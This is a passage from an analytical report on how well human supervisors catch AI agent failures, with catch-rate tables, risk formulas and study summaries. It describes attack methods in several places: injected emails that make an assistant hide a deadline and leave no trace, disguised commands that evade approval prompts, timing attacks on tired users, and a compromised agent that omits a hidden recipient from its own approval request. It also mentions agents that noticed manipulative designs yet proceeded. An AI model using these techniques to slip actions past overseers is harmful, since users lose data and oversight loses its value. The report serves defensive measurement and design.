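The comparison is also with people working alone, so it is a poor measure of how much a supervisor adds to an agent. An earlier part of the study, which tested Operator without a supervisor, is a better guide. Operator avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user for confirmation in the other five, where the outcome probably depended most on the person. Participants supervising Operator avoided the manipulation 25% of the time when a site falsely implied that they had to register, and 82% of the time when it used a confusingly worded consent question. The average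 over the five tasks was 54%. About 11 people supervised each task, so the figures for individual tasks are rough.

Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This is encouraging, because a supervisor can block an attack without working out what the attacker is doing. However, the user also loses whatever the agent would have finished.

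Supervision had other drawbacks. People tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and some never saw the alternatives. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser, and thirteen had to guess why it had done something.

Instructions planted for an agent should be harder for a supervisor to catch than dark patterns, because a dark pattern appears on the screen, while an attacker can hide instructions in text that the user never opens.

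### Everyday actions that nobody requested

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the highest overall catch rate. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart.

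This is compatible with Anthropic's 13.6%. People should be more likely to notice a problem in Yan's study, because more than a third of the actions were unwanted, the prompts described the actions in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The rate also depended heavily on the action. Only 12% of these participants refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling. Many people would probably welcome the phone call, so approving it isn't necessarily a lapse.

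For another 44 participants, an automated reviewer approved eight of the necessary actions, so they saw 10 prompts instead of 18. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. Removing harmless prompts did not raise the catch rate here, though a session of 18 actions may be too short for approval fatigue to develop.

The remaining 35 participants first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action and 46% among those with the automated reviewer. Overall, they blocked only 40% of these actions, yet they felt about as much in control as the others. Yan's study does not show why they approved more. Perhaps writing the rules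 made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

People sometimes approve an agent's permission requests without reading them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual behavior is probably worse. One interviewee said that when prompts appear every ten seconds, answering them defeats the purpose of working faster.

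Users who read an approval prompt can still miss a dangerous action. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them enough to judge the action (some reports involved both). Training users to read more carefully would not have prevented the cases with uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

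How closely people read a request also depends on how it looks. In Salerno's survey, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A harmful command that looks like an expected installation step doesn't prompt either kind of extra checking.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, a study of 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. Which of four ways of supervising people used affected how often they encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected them. When supervision centred on a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once one became visible. Intervention depended partly on people recognising that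 a risky moment needed their judgement. In the formula, planning mainly reduces the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, while the catch rate depends more on whether the dangerous ones stand out.

### The catch rates compared

The table gives relaxation factors, 1/(1 − h), as before. The figure for Tang and colleagues covers only the five tasks in which Operator by itself would have asked the user.

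| Study | Type of failure | Form of review | Length or stage of session | Caught | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | Approval prompt | Early | 17% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | Approval prompt | After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 |
| Yan | Unrequested everyday action | Approval of every action | 18 prompts | 60% | 2.5 |
| Yan | Unrequested everyday action | Prompts left after automated review | 10 prompts | 54% | 2.2 |
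| Yan | Unrequested everyday action | The user's own rules | 11 prompts on average | 40% | 1.7 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | Review of finished code | First three tasks | 28% | 1.4 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | Review of finished code | Last three tasks, after feedback | 51% | 2.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Manipulative website | Watching a recording | Eight tasks | 54% | 2.2 |

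Even with a supervisor who matched the highest of these catch rates, a company could accept an attack success rate only two and a half times as high as it could with no supervisor. Chemical plants credit a well-trained operator with reducing risk tenfold, which would take a catch rate of 90%, far above any rate in the table.

None of the studies reproduces the case that matters most for manipulation, in which a developer doing real work meets one injected command among hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic's study comes closest. A company whose coding agent relies on approval prompts can reasonably assume a catch rate between 5% and 17% until it has measured its own, and a lower rate for sessions that show no prompts.

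### Measuring the catch rate with planted commands

A company can use Anthropic's method in its own product. The software occasionally replaces the text of a real approval prompt with a dangerous command. Whichever button the user presses, the software discards the planted command, tells the user it was a test, and shows the original request. The planted text should contain no real passwords or working addresses, in case the user copies it elsewhere.

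The planted commands should match the harms the company is worried about. One set might send a credentials file to an unknown address, another might delete a shared folder, and a third might run an innocent-looking script with harmful contents. The company should report a separate catch rate for each set, because an average could hide that users catch most deletions but almost no leaks. It can reuse some commands that the agent attempted in the company's own security tests after an attack succeeded.

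Each user should see a planted command only rarely, at a random point in an ordinary session. Random timing allows a fair comparison of early and late prompts. The company can then weight the results by where its prompts actually occur, as in the 200-prompt example, and count sessions and commands that produce no prompt as misses.

A test that plants dangerous commands should also record how often users refuse harmless prompts. A user who refuses everything catches every planted command but gets no work done. If users refuse planted commands only slightly more often than harmless ones, their refusals are mostly chance. A chance refusal blocks that attempt, but the user may well approve the command when the agent asks again.

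A small test is enough to show that supervision is weak. Suppose 200 users each see one planted command and 27 (13.5%) refuse it. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 9% to 19%, which gives a relaxation factor between 1.10 and 1.23, so a larger test would hardly change the requirement. If 180 users refuse, the interval is about 85% to 93% and the factor is between 6.7 and 15. A company with that result should use 6.7 or run a larger test.

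The same approach works for people who review finished work. The company can plant a harmless defect in a completed change, block the change from taking effect, and count how many reviewers object. It should count a catch only if the review comes early enough to prevent the harm, so catching a leak that happened while the agent was still working doesn't count.

Testing may make users more alert. If the company plans to keep planting commands, that added alertness is part of the protection, and later results are the right ones to use. If it tests once and stops, only each person's response to their first planted command shows how they supervise when nobody is testing them. Telling staff that tests will occur, without saying when, is fair to them but may raise the measured catch rate. Punishing those who fail would probably raise it further, by teaching people to refuse anything unfamiliar,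 including actions they need.

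## Allowing for supervision that weakens as the agent improves

A measured catch rate describes how well people supervise one version of an agent. If a better version is released, people may watch it less closely, which would make the old figure too high. In the worst case, a more robust agent could do more harm than the one it replaced.

### Koopman and Osyk's five regions

Koopman and Osyk analysed this problem for road tests of automated vehicles. As in the basic formula, they multiply the automation's failure rate by the safety driver's. If the driver's failure rate were constant, halving the automation's failures would halve the harm. But they argue that drivers become less reliable as the automation fails less often, and that this relationship is nonlinear, with five distinct regions.

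| Region | How often the automation fails | What happens to supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every few seconds, dangerously | The driver should stop the test, and the car should not be on public roads |
| 2 | Moderately often | The driver expects a failure soon and stays alert, but may respond badly or eventually tire |
| 3 | Infrequently | The driver loses focus and responds late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequently, and the car usually detects the problem | Even a fairly disengaged driver can cope if the warning comes early enough |
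| 5 | Essentially never | The driver has almost nothing to do, and it is hard to know how well they would do it |

The third region is the most dangerous because failures are too rare to keep a person alert but still too common to be safe. Koopman and Osyk drew one curve for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder to supervise. For part of the second curve, the test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. Both curves are hypothetical, so they cannot show whether a real system has a dangerous region or where it would begin.

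A company may be tempted to relax supervision as its cars improve. Koopman and Osyk recommend stricter monitoring and more training while a system moves from the second region to the third. Uber instead reduced supervision when it removed the second person from its test cars.

The fourth region, where the car detects trouble and calls the driver, is particularly hard for AI agents. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its task doesn't detect any trouble, so the warning has to come from something else, such as an automated reviewer.

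### When hardening backfires

Let m(s) be the supervisors' miss rate when the agent's attack success rate is s. This is the 1 − h of the basic formula, except that it can now change with s. The residual risk per attack is

s·m(s)

Suppose developers harden the agent, lowering its attack success rate from s₀ to s₁, and the miss rate rises from m₀ to m₁. The hardening backfires if s₁·m₁ is greater than s₀·m₀, or equivalently if

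m₁/m₀ > s₀/s₁

In other words, the miss rate has to grow by a larger factor than s shrinks. The table gives invented numbers for three versions of an agent.

| Attack success rate (s) | Miss rate (m) | Residual risk per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 0.475% |

From the first version to the second, s halves but the miss rate rises to two and a half times its previous value, so the risk rises by 25%. From the second to the third, s falls to a tenth of its previous value while the miss rate nearly doubles, so the risk falls by about 80%.

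A company that will tolerate a risk of 2.2% per attack can accept the first and third versions but not the second. If it measured an 80% catch rate with the first version and assumed that rate still held for the second, it would expect a risk of 1%, but the actual risk would be 2.5%.

The miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the new risk, s₁·m₁, is never more than s₁. If s₁ is below the old residual risk, s₀·m₀, the new risk must be lower than the old one. In the example, any agent with an s below 2% is safer than the first version, even if its supervisors catch nothing.

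Since m₀ equals 1 minus the old catch rate, hardening is certain to help if it cuts s by a larger percentage than the old catch rate. If supervisors caught 80% of harmful actions, a cut of more than 80% is certain to help, but a smaller one might backfire. If they caught 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, a cut of more than 13.6% is enough.

So a company whose coding agent relies on approval prompts can halve s without worrying about this effect, because its users provide so little protection that losing it would not matter much. Backfiring is a serious possibility only where supervision works well. Even there, hardening cannot multiply the risk by more than the old relaxation factor, which is 5 for a catch rate of 80%.

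### How fast the miss rate rises

The experiments on rare targets roughly test whether miss rates rise fast enough. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made tools rarer in images of bags, volunteers missed a larger share of the tools but fewer in total. In 1,000 bags, they would have missed 35 tools when half the bags contained one, 16 when 1 in 10 did, and 3 when 1 in 100 did. In the mammogram study, cancers were about fifty times rarer in normal work than in the laboratory, but the miss rate was only two and a half times as high.

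*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found an effect in the same direction among people who label data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in that condition. If most people miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

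The baggage-screening game is a possible exception. Players missed the rarest items at about nine times the rate of the more common ones, which appeared at least 6.7 times as often. They would have missed more of the rarest items in total only if the common ones appeared less than about nine times as often, which seems unlikely.

These experiments suggest that rarity alone seldom makes hardening backfire. They do not cover the trust that builds over months of using the same system.

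*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a reason the miss rate might jump instead of rising gradually. It models someone who checks another person's draft only when checking is worth the time. In its example, checking a set of financial figures takes 27 minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 10 hours. Checking every set therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. A reviewer who followed this rule and never overlooked anything would catch every error if 5% of drafts had one, but would stop checking if that share fell to 4%. The share of drafts with an uncaught error would then rise from zero to 4%.

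The reviewer is still better off, because at an error rate of 4%, skipping the check loses an average of 24 minutes per draft to uncaught errors but saves 27. The agent's improvement does damage only if the errors harm someone other than the reviewer, as when a developer approves commands that could leak a customer's data.

The paper tested its predictions on a Claude model acting as the reviewer. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in exactly the predicted pattern. This is not direct evidence about people. But people will have different thresholds, so the average miss rate of a large group should rise more gradually than that of any one member.

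### Everyday performance and robustness

So far, the miss rate has depended on s. This is somewhat misleading for AI agents, because users rarely see attacks and they judge an agent mainly by how well it does ordinary work.

In the earlier example, the company's agents meet 10,000 planted pages a year and also attempt 1,000 harmful actions through ordinary errors. With an s of 2%, the agents attempt 200 leaks. If developers halve s, total harmful attempts fall from 1,200 to 1,100 across all the company's users. Hardly any users would notice the change, so hardening alone should have little effect on their attention.

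Successful attacks can also go unseen, and a user who never discovers an attack has no reason to watch more closely afterwards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the large public competition that CAISI also described. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final response to the user. In one, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user might miss the deadline without learning that the agent was at fault. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, although they could see more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers can.

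The greater danger is an agent that becomes more capable without becoming more robust. Its users see fewer mistakes and watch it less closely, while attackers succeed against it as often as before. In the table, which also uses invented numbers, the improved agent makes a tenth as many ordinary errors, and the miss rate rises from 40% to 90%.

| Harmful actions a year | Old agent | More capable agent |
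|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors attempted | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leaks attempted (s = 2%) | 200 | 200 |
| Ordinary errors that take effect | 400 | 90 |
| Leaks that take effect | 80 | 180 |
| Total that take effect | 480 | 270 |

The company is right to release the more capable agent, since total harm falls by 44%. But leaks more than double, and to keep them at 80, developers would have to reduce s from 2% to about 0.9%, even though attackers haven't changed anything.

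This would matter less if capable models were automatically robust, but the evidence for that is weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against 13 models with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Higher-scoring models were slightly more robust, but the correlation could be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's three models, the more capable ones were more robust. The researchers concluded that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

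In two later benchmarks, capability was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, its successor GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control physical equipment. When GPT-6-Astra used more reasoning effort, the overall attack success rate rose from 72% to 94%. That figure includes cases where the user directly asked for something harmful, and the model became better at completing the task. Planted instructions worked between 82% and 91% of the time in all five settings tested, so more reasoning neither reliably protected against them nor clearly made them more effective.

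A weak supervisor might also make the agent less robust. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if a developer trained an agent on its users' approvals, every dangerous command that someone approved without reading would count as acceptable behaviour. s would then rise as the catch rate fell.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people less careful, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

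One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and the instructions told them roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters judged 32 more without feedback. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
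|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those working alone, while those with the better AI spent no extra time. This is fairly strong evidence that people put in less effort when they believe the AI is better.

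The evidence that their decisions got worse is much weaker. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave more credit for confident correct decisions and less for confident wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

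Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Either difference could have changed how hard people worked. If the wording did, a company could make its users less attentive just by advertising that its agent resists prompt injection, even if users noticed no difference in the agent's work.

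His main objection is that the AI, which was 85% accurate, would have done better alone. Recruiters overruled it often enough to bring accuracy down to 74%, so he would remove them from the task. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* similarly describes research in which people working with highly reliable AI often do worse than the AI alone.

That argument does not carry over directly to approval prompts, because a user who refuses a harmless command delays the work but leaks nothing, whereas a recruiter who overrules good advice makes a wrong decision. The risk with a supervisor, s·m, can't be higher than the risk without one, s, so the argument for removing the supervisor has to be that supervision takes too much time and work.

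Dell'Acqua also modeled the effect mathematically. A recruiter can either follow the AI or investigate, which always reveals the right answer but lowers the recruiter's payoff by C. If C is 0.1, investigating is worthwhile only when the candidate's chance of being good, given the AI's recommendation, is between 10% and 90%. Every decision is correct with a useless AI, because the recruiter investigates everyone, and with a perfect AI, because its recommendations are always right. In between, the recruiter sometimes trusts a wrong recommendation, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

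The rise at the far end matches the limit on backfiring, because an AI that makes few enough errors does little harm even if nobody checks it. The fall at the near end depends heavily on the assumption that people are right whenever they try. Dell'Acqua made that assumption for simplicity, but the recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Keeping an agent less reliable on purpose

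An employer might benefit from using a worse AI if a better one would make people careless. Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled an employer who decides how much to invest in an AI's reliability and whether the AI or an employee has the final say (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). In their model, an employer who needs the employee's effort is more likely to give that person the final say, invest less in reliability, and accept a biased AI.

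Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains the reasoning. When the AI has the final say but is imperfect, the best result may come from one that errs often enough to keep its human colleagues attentive. When the employee has the final say, it can even help if the AI makes choices the employee dislikes, because the employee then has a reason to investigate and overrule them. This theoretical model shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are.

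For an AI agent, keeping s high would add harm but make users almost no more attentive, because they rarely see attacks. The only version of the proposal worth considering keeps the agent robust but lets it make more ordinary mistakes.

In the earlier example, the more capable agent makes 100 ordinary errors and attempts 200 leaks a year, and 270 of these take effect at a miss rate of 90%. If extra mistakes brought the miss rate back down to 40%, the company could add up to 375 of them before total harm returned to the same level. But supervisors would then have to catch 60% of errors and leaks, which is the highest catch rate in any of the studies of people supervising agents.

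The result is worse with the figures from Anthropic's test, where testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in one. If deliberate mistakes kept people as alert as they were at the start, the company could add only about 43 a year before it lost more than it gained. So few mistakes, divided among all its users, seem unlikely to keep people that alert. Users would also lose time refusing the ones they caught.

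Experiments with other kinds of automation give further reasons for doubt:

- *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.
- According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automation that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than having none.
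- People already rely on automation too little in one respect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic aids in which people relied more on better automation, but by less than its improvement justified. The recruiters who overruled a perfect AI 15% of the time fit this pattern.

Catching ordinary mistakes would also be poor practice for catching leaks, since research on rare targets suggests that people improve mainly at finding the kinds of targets they have already seen. Unlike the employee in Athey's model, a user who gets tired of correcting the agent can often turn off the prompts.

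A company that wants more attentive users doesn't need to make its agent worse, because planted test commands can give users some experience of dangerous actions without letting the actions run. The company should also remeasure the catch rate whenever the agent's everyday performance improves noticeably, even if s has not changed. Until it has the new figure, the only limit on s certain to be strict enough is T/N, which assumes that supervisors catch nothing.

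## Allowing for attackers who choose the moment and the disguise

The catch rates given so far are averages over the failures each study happened to include, and the basic formula, N·s·(1 − h), treats them as unrelated to the agent's own failures. But attackers can repeat the attacks that work, which are those that both fool the agent and get past its supervisor.

### When the agent and the supervisor fail together

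Let s(x) be the attack success rate for attacks of kind x, and m(x) the supervisor's miss rate for the actions they lead to. If the two layers fail independently within each kind of attack, the chance that an attack gets past both is

average of s(x) × average of m(x) + covariance of s(x) and m(x)

The covariance is positive if the attacks that fool the agent most often also lead to the actions that supervisors miss most often. It is negative if those attacks lead to the actions that supervisors catch most often.

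*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this formula to breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and an expert decides whether to recall the patient. Even if the expert and the software examine the image separately, they may miss the same cancers because some cancers are hard for both to see. The paper warns against assuming that the two fail independently, or predicting a system's failures from averages alone.

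In this invented example, half of all attacks lead to a plainly dangerous command and half to a disguised one.

| Kind of attack | Agent gives in | Supervisor misses | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Disguised | 9% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Average | 5% | 50% | 3.7% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.5%, but 3.7% of attacks get past both layers. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the covariance. An attacker who uses only disguised attacks succeeds 7.2% of the time, almost three times the 2.5% estimate.

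A company can allow for the covariance by measuring how often supervisors miss the actions its agent attempts after successful attacks. Nine in ten of those actions would be disguised, so supervisors would miss 74% of them, and 5% × 74% gives the correct 3.7%. But this figure still understates the risk if attackers stop using plain attacks. The company therefore needs to measure each kind of attack separately and base its requirement on the kind with the highest product of s(x) and m(x).

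Now suppose the agent gives in to 9% of plain attacks and 1% of disguised ones. Its average is still 5%, but plain attacks get past both layers 1.8% of the time and disguised ones 0.8%. An attacker who picks the better option now succeeds a quarter as often as before. An agent's average robustness therefore matters less than whether it resists the attacks its supervisors would miss.

Strigini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with illustrative figures for breast screening. In their example, 10% of cancers were difficult to detect, and the expert and software together missed 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's failures on easy cancers by 90% lowered that figure to 18.7%. The same cut for difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%, even though they were much rarer. The difference arose because experts relied more on the software's help with difficult cancers.

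Disguise increases harm the most where supervision was good to begin with, because even a perfect disguise can only multiply the harm by the old relaxation factor.

### People and agents on the same manipulative pages

*SusBench* (2025) provides some evidence that people and AI agents share weaknesses. The study added dark patterns to websites and gave the same tasks to 29 people and five agents. People avoided the manipulation 67.5% of the time, and the best agent, which used GPT-5, avoided it 68.3% of the time. People and agents also tended to fall for the same designs. The last column multiplies their failure rates for each type of dark pattern, which assumes that people and agents fail independently within each type.

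| Type of manipulation | People failed | GPT-5 agent failed | Both would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Preselected option | 56% | 63% | 35% |
| Confusing wording | 53% | 57% | 30% |
| Disguised advertisement | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| Average of the other five types | 9% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Average of all nine types | 31% | 29% | 17% |

Multiplying the overall averages gives a predicted 9% chance that both fail, about half the 17% in the table. A designer who used only hidden information would get past both 75% of the time. These percentages don't apply to approval prompts, because the people did the tasks themselves instead of supervising an agent, and because dark patterns differ from planted instructions.

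The people and agents differed most where they had different information. Some pop-up ads had close buttons that were hard to see. The GPT-5 agent, which received the page's underlying code as well as a screenshot, handled all of these pop-ups. People failed with 14% of them, and two agents that saw only screenshots failed with about 35%. Two layers of protection are less likely to fail together if they work from different information.

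Tang and colleagues also found that people and agents struggled with similar dark patterns, people because they skimmed or accepted familiar requests out of habit, and agents because they put finishing the task first. Two models noticed a pre-ticked box for consent to share information but left it ticked. When a shop slipped an extra item into the cart, one model noticed the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway, but 70% of people working alone corrected it. A supervisor may therefore help most when the harm is visible in the result.

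### Choosing the moment

Attackers may also benefit from choosing when to act. Fan and colleagues simulated a user who relies on an AI while its recent work has been good and decides alone otherwise. Over ten tasks, two attacks did more damage than larger numbers of attacks did. The two attacks also did more damage when separated by good work than when back to back, because the simulated user had time to regain trust.

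The simulated user notices when the AI has performed badly, but real users may never discover a successful prompt injection, so repeated attacks might keep working on them. There is little research on how real people respond. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks of this general type from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

Timing, like disguise, matters more when supervision is good. Suppose supervisors catch 95% of harmful actions when fresh and 65% when tired, and spend half their time in each state. They miss 20% of attacks that arrive at random times, but 35% if every attack arrives when they are tired, which makes the harm 75% greater. With catch rates as low as those in Anthropic's test, timing makes much less difference.

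Someone who plants text on a public web page usually can't tell when an agent will read it or whether the user will be tired then, so few attackers could take full advantage of lapses in the user's attention.

### Attacks that leave no time to react

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on software that keeps a car in its lane. The attack took the car out of its lane in under 0.903 seconds on average, while drivers take an average of 2.5 seconds to react to a road hazard. On those figures, even a driver who never looked away would usually react too late.

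Later work suggests that drivers could prevent some of these accidents. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated similar attacks on a newer version of the same software. Simulated drivers who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by attacks on the steering, while those who took 2.5 seconds prevented 48% and those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. These drivers followed fixed rules, and the researchers did not test real cars, so the effect of reaction time is more informative than the exact percentages.

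In the same simulations, a backup was much less effective when it relied on the same information as the system it protected. In attacks that made the software misjudge the distance to the car ahead, automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident. When the braking system used the manipulated data, it prevented only 19%.

Other researchers have questioned how well early attacks on driving software work outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published methods on commercial cars in 30 combinations of method, sign and vehicle. Only two had any effect, a success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks fooled an individual component more than 70% of the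 time but did not affect the complete driving system. Neither result measures whether a driver can react in time when an attack does work.

An approval prompt removes the time limit because the action waits for an answer, but the limit returns if the agent runs without prompts.

### Resisted attacks that the agent refers to the user

An agent that doubts an instruction may ask the user instead of refusing. It has then resisted the attack, since it hasn't acted on the instruction, but the harm still occurs if the user approves.

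Let q be the share of resisted attacks that the agent refers to the user. The residual risk per attack is

s(1 − h) + (1 − s)·q·(1 − h)

The first term covers attacks that fool the agent and get past the supervisor. The second covers attacks that the agent resists but the user approves. The table uses invented values of s and q with catch rates of 13.6%, from Anthropic's test, and 90%, which chemical plants assume for a well-trained operator.

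| Attack success rate (s) | Share referred (q) | Risk if h is 13.6% | Risk if h is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.4% | 1.09% |
| 0% | 10% | 8.6% | 1.00% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.86% | 0.10% |

With a careless user, making the agent perfectly robust lowers the risk only from 9.4% to 8.6%. If the agent instead refused every attack it would have referred to the user, the risk would fall to 0.86%, even though it still gave in to 1% of attacks.

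The limit derived earlier for s therefore applies to s + (1 − s)·q, the share of attacks that either fool the agent or reach the user as a question. In the example with 100,000 attempts a year and a limit of 10 harmful actions, that share can be at most 0.0116% when the catch rate is 13.6%. An agent that referred 10% of attacks to the user would lead to 8,640 harmful actions a year, even if it were never fooled itself.

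Cutting s from 1% to zero still prevents more harm when users are careless (0.78 percentage points, compared with 0.09 when they are careful). But it leaves a much larger risk from referrals, which lowering s cannot reduce.

If developers lower s by teaching the agent to ask the user, careless users may get no benefit. Suppose one version gives in to 2% of attacks, and the next gives in to 1% and refers the other 1% to the user with a warning. A test of the agent alone would show that s had halved. Attentive users might catch 50% of ordinary dangerous requests and 95% of those with a warning, so their risk falls from 1% to 0.55%. Users who ignore the warning and catch 13.6% either way face a risk of about 1.7% with both versions.

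Agents may also refer to their supervisors the cases that people find hardest. In the study by Tang and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator stopped to ask the user in only five tasks, the same five that people working alone handled worst. They avoided the manipulation in those tasks 33% of the time on average, compared with 90% in the other eleven. The average for the five rose to 54% when people supervised Operator, so the referrals may have helped, but a catch rate averaged over all kinds of action would still overstate how often supervisors catch manipulation in these cases.

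*SusBench* happened to test an agent with an extremely careless user. One of OpenAI's agents asked for confirmation so often that the researchers had another model answer it, with instructions to say yes to permission requests. The agent avoided 64% of the manipulations, about the same as the other four agents (62% to 68%).

### When refusing is better than asking

Refusing also has a cost, because some doubtful actions are what the user wants. Let p be the probability that a doubtful action comes from an attack, L the loss if the attack succeeds, and B the cost of refusing a legitimate action. Ignoring the time it takes to answer and any legitimate actions the user refuses by mistake, asking is better when

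p(1 − h)L < (1 − p)B

Suppose one doubtful action in 100 comes from an attack, a successful attack costs $40,000, and refusing a legitimate action costs $50 of the user's time. Always refusing then costs an average of $49.50 per doubtful action. Asking costs an average of $40 if the user catches 90% of attacks, but $346 if the user catches 13.6%. The agent should ask the first user and refuse for the second. If a successful attack cost only $4,000, asking the second user would cost about $35, so the agent should ask both.

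Refusal suits actions that are harmful, irreversible and rarely part of the task, such as sending a password file to an address the user never mentioned. A user who wants the file sent can give the instruction directly, which takes more thought than clicking "allow". But if an agent refuses too often, its users may turn off its safeguards.

Asking makes more sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a client. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can resolve such cases, because the request doesn't contain the necessary information. They cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. They propose combining automatic filtering with human judgment where needed.

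Supervisors might also think more about an open-ended question than about a request for permission, because they can't answer "Who should receive this file?" by clicking "allow". None of the studies of approval prompts discussed here tested this.

### What an approval should show and cover

An attacker who has taken control of an agent may also control what the user sees. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects the user only if the compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval applies to exactly the action that then runs. European payment rules similarly make the code a customer enters valid only for the amount and recipient shown.

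Suppose a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their manager, and the agent adds a hidden outside recipient. If the agent writes the approval request, it can describe the email and leave out the extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues compared this with a request that separate, trusted software generates from the action itself, which lists both recipients. They showed both versions to 15 language models acting as automated reviewers. All 15 approved the request written by the agent and refused the one generated by the trusted software.

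Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the trusted display. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted display, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

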